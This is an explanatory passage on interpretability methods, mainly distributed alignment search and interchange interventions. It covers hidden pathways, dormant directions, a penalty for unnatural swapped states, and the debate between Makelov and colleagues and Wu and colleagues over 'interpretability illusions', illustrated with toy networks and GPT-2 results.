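| Pattern | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A pattern, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| Second A pattern, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| First B pattern, (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Second B pattern, (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B pattern plus vector, (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
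| Second B pattern plus vector, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| Average of the A patterns, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |

The vector changes both B patterns to class A, so a researcher who recorded only the class would report complete success. But the first B pattern changes class only through unit 3, which is inactive for all four natural patterns. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. The network never uses unit 3 to recognise class A, so this change is not evidence of how it normally recognises that class.

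The second B pattern changes class through unit 1, as the first A pattern does. But the result still depends on the 0.5 in the fourth position, which is left over from class B. Both natural A patterns have 0 there, and if the altered pattern did as well, it would score 0.

The last row of the table shows that an average of realisers need not be a realiser. Each A pattern activates a different unit, and their average is too weak to activate either unit. This matters for any method that uses averages, including mean ablation. However, the example depends on weighting the two A patterns equally, because every unequal mixture of them scores above 0.

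That balance weakens Grant and colleagues' argument that the change of class came from leaving the natural range. They report that moving an altered pattern to the nearest mixture of natural A patterns switches off unit 3 and removes the change of class. But the nearest mixture is the exact midpoint, the only mixture that the network does not recognise as class A. The activity of unit 3 is better evidence of a hidden pathway.

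### Harmless and harmful departures

A departure from the states a network normally enters is harmless to many claims if it lies in the null space, where changes have no effect on later computation. Suppose a coordinate encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, and later layers use only its sign. For plural subjects, its value is usually 1 in short sentences and 3 in long ones. Copying a 1 into a long sentence creates an unusual combination, but the network produces the same verb form as it would with a 3. The swap is still good evidence that the coordinate controls the verb's form.

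Whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim. Unit 3 is no problem for an engineer who only wants the network to output class A, but it undermines a claim about how the network recognises that class. Similarly, a change that doesn't affect a network's final output may still alter intermediate steps, and so invalidate a claim about one of them.

Grant and colleagues suggest a practical test:

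1. Find the natural patterns closest to the altered one.
2. Fit a line, plane or similar flat surface through them, and find the nearest point on it to the altered pattern.
3. Subtract that point from the altered pattern to get the departure.
4. Add the departure to many natural patterns and check whether the output changes.

For the first altered B pattern, with the two A patterns as neighbours, the departure is (0, 0, 0, −0.5). Whether it counts as harmless depends on which output the researcher records. Adding it to any of the four natural patterns leaves the class unchanged, but adding it to either A pattern also activates unit 3, which doubles the score, from 0.25 to 0.5 for one and from 0.5 to 1 for the other.

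*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library with a simpler check for reward models, the networks that score responses during a language model's training. The check flags altered patterns that lie far from natural ones, relative to how much the natural patterns vary in each direction. It then classes a flagged pattern as harmless if it has little effect on the score and harmful if it has a large effect. This rule is risky because a swap that works as intended should also have a large effect, and a pattern that has little effect in one test may have a large effect in another.

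### Changes that appear only in other contexts

An extended version of the four-input network shows how a departure can stay hidden. It has a third class, C, and a number c that represents the context. It calculates a score for each class from the outputs of the three units and chooses the highest, with ties going to the earlier letter:

A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3
B = 0.25
C = unit 3 + c − 1

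When the vector is added to the first B pattern, A and B both score 0.25 and C scores c − 0.5. The network therefore outputs A, as intended, until c rises above 0.75, and then it outputs C. No natural pattern produces C unless c is above 1.25, so if c is 1, the intervention produces a class that neither A patterns nor B patterns would produce in that context.

Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. An experiment in which c is always below 0.75 would never reveal it. They recommend testing an intervention in different contexts and reporting any departure outside the null space, but nobody can test every context. A steering vector that seems safe in a chat could therefore have unexpected effects on other tasks.

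### Pulling swapped states towards natural ones

Grant and colleagues' remedy is to add a penalty to DAS training for unnatural patterns. For each swap, they find natural patterns in which every variable has the value that the swap is meant to produce, and average them to get a target. If h(new) is the swapped pattern and t is the target, the penalty is

½ × (distance between h(new) and t)² − ½ × (cosine between h(new) and t)

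Training minimises the usual DAS loss plus this penalty times an adjustable weight. With small weights, swaps in a 7-billion-parameter model stayed as accurate as before, and the earth mover's distance fell.

The researchers also tested a modified penalty that applies only to the directions that carry the variables. They used it in place of the usual DAS loss on a small network that sorted synthetic patterns into ten classes. Two coordinates of each pattern determined its class, and the other 16 were random noise.

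| Training | Earth mover's distance | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Usual DAS loss | 0.032 | 99.7% |
| Modified penalty only | 0.007 | 99.9% |

The penalty also helped when the researchers learned an alignment map on one group of classes and tested it on another. Across 30 training runs, accuracy on the new classes was about 3.4 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in the distance. But the runs used different training losses, so the distance may not have caused the lower accuracy.

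The remedy is limited because it reduces all departures, including harmless ones, and a smaller departure can still activate a hidden pathway. It also needs natural patterns with the right combination of values. The 7-billion-parameter model's dataset contained so few of these that Grant and colleagues had to generate extra inputs. There may be no natural patterns for a singular version of "the scissors".

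Averaging can also produce a target that the network assigns to the wrong class. In the four-input network, the target for class A would be (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which falls in class B. The usual DAS loss would discourage this, but the modified penalty alone would not. The synthetic task avoids the problem because each class forms a single cluster, so its average is a typical member.

### A direction that works but may not be used

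Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had earlier described a specific way in which swaps along a direction can mislead. The direction combines two others:

- A disconnected direction varies with the feature, but the output ignores it.
- A dormant direction can change the output, but hardly varies in ordinary runs.

Their example is a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden values are (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The third value carries the input to the output. The first is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant because it is always 0.

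Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Copying h₃ from the source changes the hidden pattern from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. Swapping along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ also gives 5. The base and source patterns differ along that direction because h₁ differs, and the swap spreads this difference equally over h₁ and h₂. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, but the new pattern, (3, 2, 1), is one that no input produces, because h₂ is 0 for every input.

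Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, a task where the model should answer with the name that appears only once. The feature was whether the correct name came first or second. Earlier research had found that the multilayer perceptron in layer 8 contributed little to this task. It has 3,072 hidden units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its hidden layer don't affect its output.

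DAS nevertheless found a direction in the hidden layer that appeared to carry the order of the names. The table compares this direction with one in the residual stream. The score gap is the correct name's score minus the other name's. If an intervention removes more than 100 per cent of the gap, the model favours the other name on average.

| What the swap copies | Perceptron: share of gap removed | Perceptron: predictions changed | Residual stream: share of gap removed | Residual stream: predictions changed |
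|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| DAS direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole pattern | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

If the direction works as it appears to, removing the part that does not affect the output should not change the intervention's effect. In the perceptron, doing so eliminated most of the effect. Swapping the perceptron's whole pattern even made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. The residual-stream direction passed both tests, but the part removed there was only an approximation. Every direction in the residual stream is read by at least one later component, so Makelov and colleagues used the part that three attention heads important for the task do not read.

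The swap also made the perceptron's output strongly affect how those attention heads chose between the names, though the output barely affected that choice in ordinary runs.

Makelov and colleagues expect many perceptrons to contain such directions. If one component passes a feature to another through the residual stream, any perceptron in between can also read the feature, so some of the perceptron's ignored directions will vary with the feature. Its output weights almost always allow some other direction to influence the later component. These two directions can combine into a working one even if the perceptron plays no part in the task. Makelov and colleagues also found a working direction after replacing the perceptron's weights with random ones, which supports this explanation.

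They saw the same effect with facts in GPT2-XL. DAS found directions that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the change disappeared when they removed the ignored part of the direction or swapped the whole perceptron pattern. They showed that a well-known method for editing facts in a model's weights can work in almost the same way. This could explain why such edits succeed even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where a model stores a fact.

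### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that there is no reason to expect natural variation in a layer to avoid the directions that later layers don't use. A feature spread across many numbers will therefore usually have an unused part, and a swap that relies on that part is an ordinary result of how networks encode information.

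Their main evidence is that even the correct direction in the copying network fails the test. The third number's direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of an ignored part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along the remainder alone changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20 per cent of the full effect.

This figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, would make the loss larger. In fact it restores the full effect, and the output becomes 5. But the test still cannot identify the correct direction:

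| Direction in the copying network | Effect kept, remainder not rescaled | Effect kept, remainder rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Third number | 20% | 100% |
| Halfway between the first and second numbers | 40% | 100% |

Without rescaling, the supposedly illusory direction does better. With rescaling, the two remainders are identical, because the output is a single number and responds to only one direction, so the dispute can't be settled with the copying network. The test is more informative on the perceptron in GPT-2 because it has 768 outputs.

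Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. They regard changing 4.2 per cent of predictions as a failure to find anything, since they often see accuracies of around 85 per cent in their own work. They add that removing half of a score gap can mean very little. For example, a swap that lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the gap without changing the answer.

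That objection is fair in general but weaker here. GPT-2's average gap was about 3.5, which makes the correct name around 33 times as likely as the other. Removing 46.7 per cent of that gap would leave the correct name about 6 times as likely. Makelov and colleagues also point out that several components contribute to the task, so changing one of them need not change the answer.

The criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues argue that many directions could pass this test simply by making the model return the source's answer, and that these directions would probably fail on other facts.

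### What would decide the dispute

The two groups largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, swaps worked 70 per cent of the time in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the perceptron. They also concluded that the perceptron carries hardly any information about the order of the names. The remaining question is what a researcher should infer when a swap succeeds by activating a dormant direction.

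One possibility is that the perceptron contains two real signals that normally cancel. Grant and colleagues give an example in which the output is

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

In natural patterns, h₁ and h₂ are always equal, so their effects on the output cancel. If the base is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the source is (3, 3, −1, −1), their outputs are 1 and −1. Copying only h₂ from the source into the base gives (1, 3, 1, 1), whose output is −1, the same as the source's, as if h₂ carried the feature.

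Makelov and colleagues doubt that such cancellation is common, though they accept that the choice of coordinates matters. Rotating the copying network's hidden activations makes the supposedly illusory direction the one that carries the input. In GPT-2, a similar change of coordinates would have to mix the perceptron's activations with the residual stream, which they argue against because perceptrons and attention heads seem to do different jobs.

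Holding the direction fixed while the input changes does not reliably show whether the network uses that direction. In the copying network, if the input changes from 1 to 5 but the halfway direction keeps its old value, the hidden pattern becomes (3, −2, 5) and the output stays at 1. The direction then appears necessary as well as sufficient, because holding it fixed also activates the dormant number.

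A better test would be to find natural inputs on which the supposed signals do not cancel. If the perceptron holds two opposing signals about the order of the names, they should be unequal in some other kind of sentence, and swapping its whole activation pattern should then change the model's answer. If they cancel for every input, the model's ordinary behaviour does not depend on them.

On the current evidence, Makelov and colleagues have the better case about this perceptron. Swapping its whole pattern did not transfer the order of the names, and a similar direction appeared even with random weights. Wu and colleagues are right that a direction is not illusory just because the network ignores part of it. Researchers can reduce the risk of finding an illusory direction by running DAS on the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend, because every update at a token position passes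 through it. They should also check whether a swap pushes later components outside their natural range.
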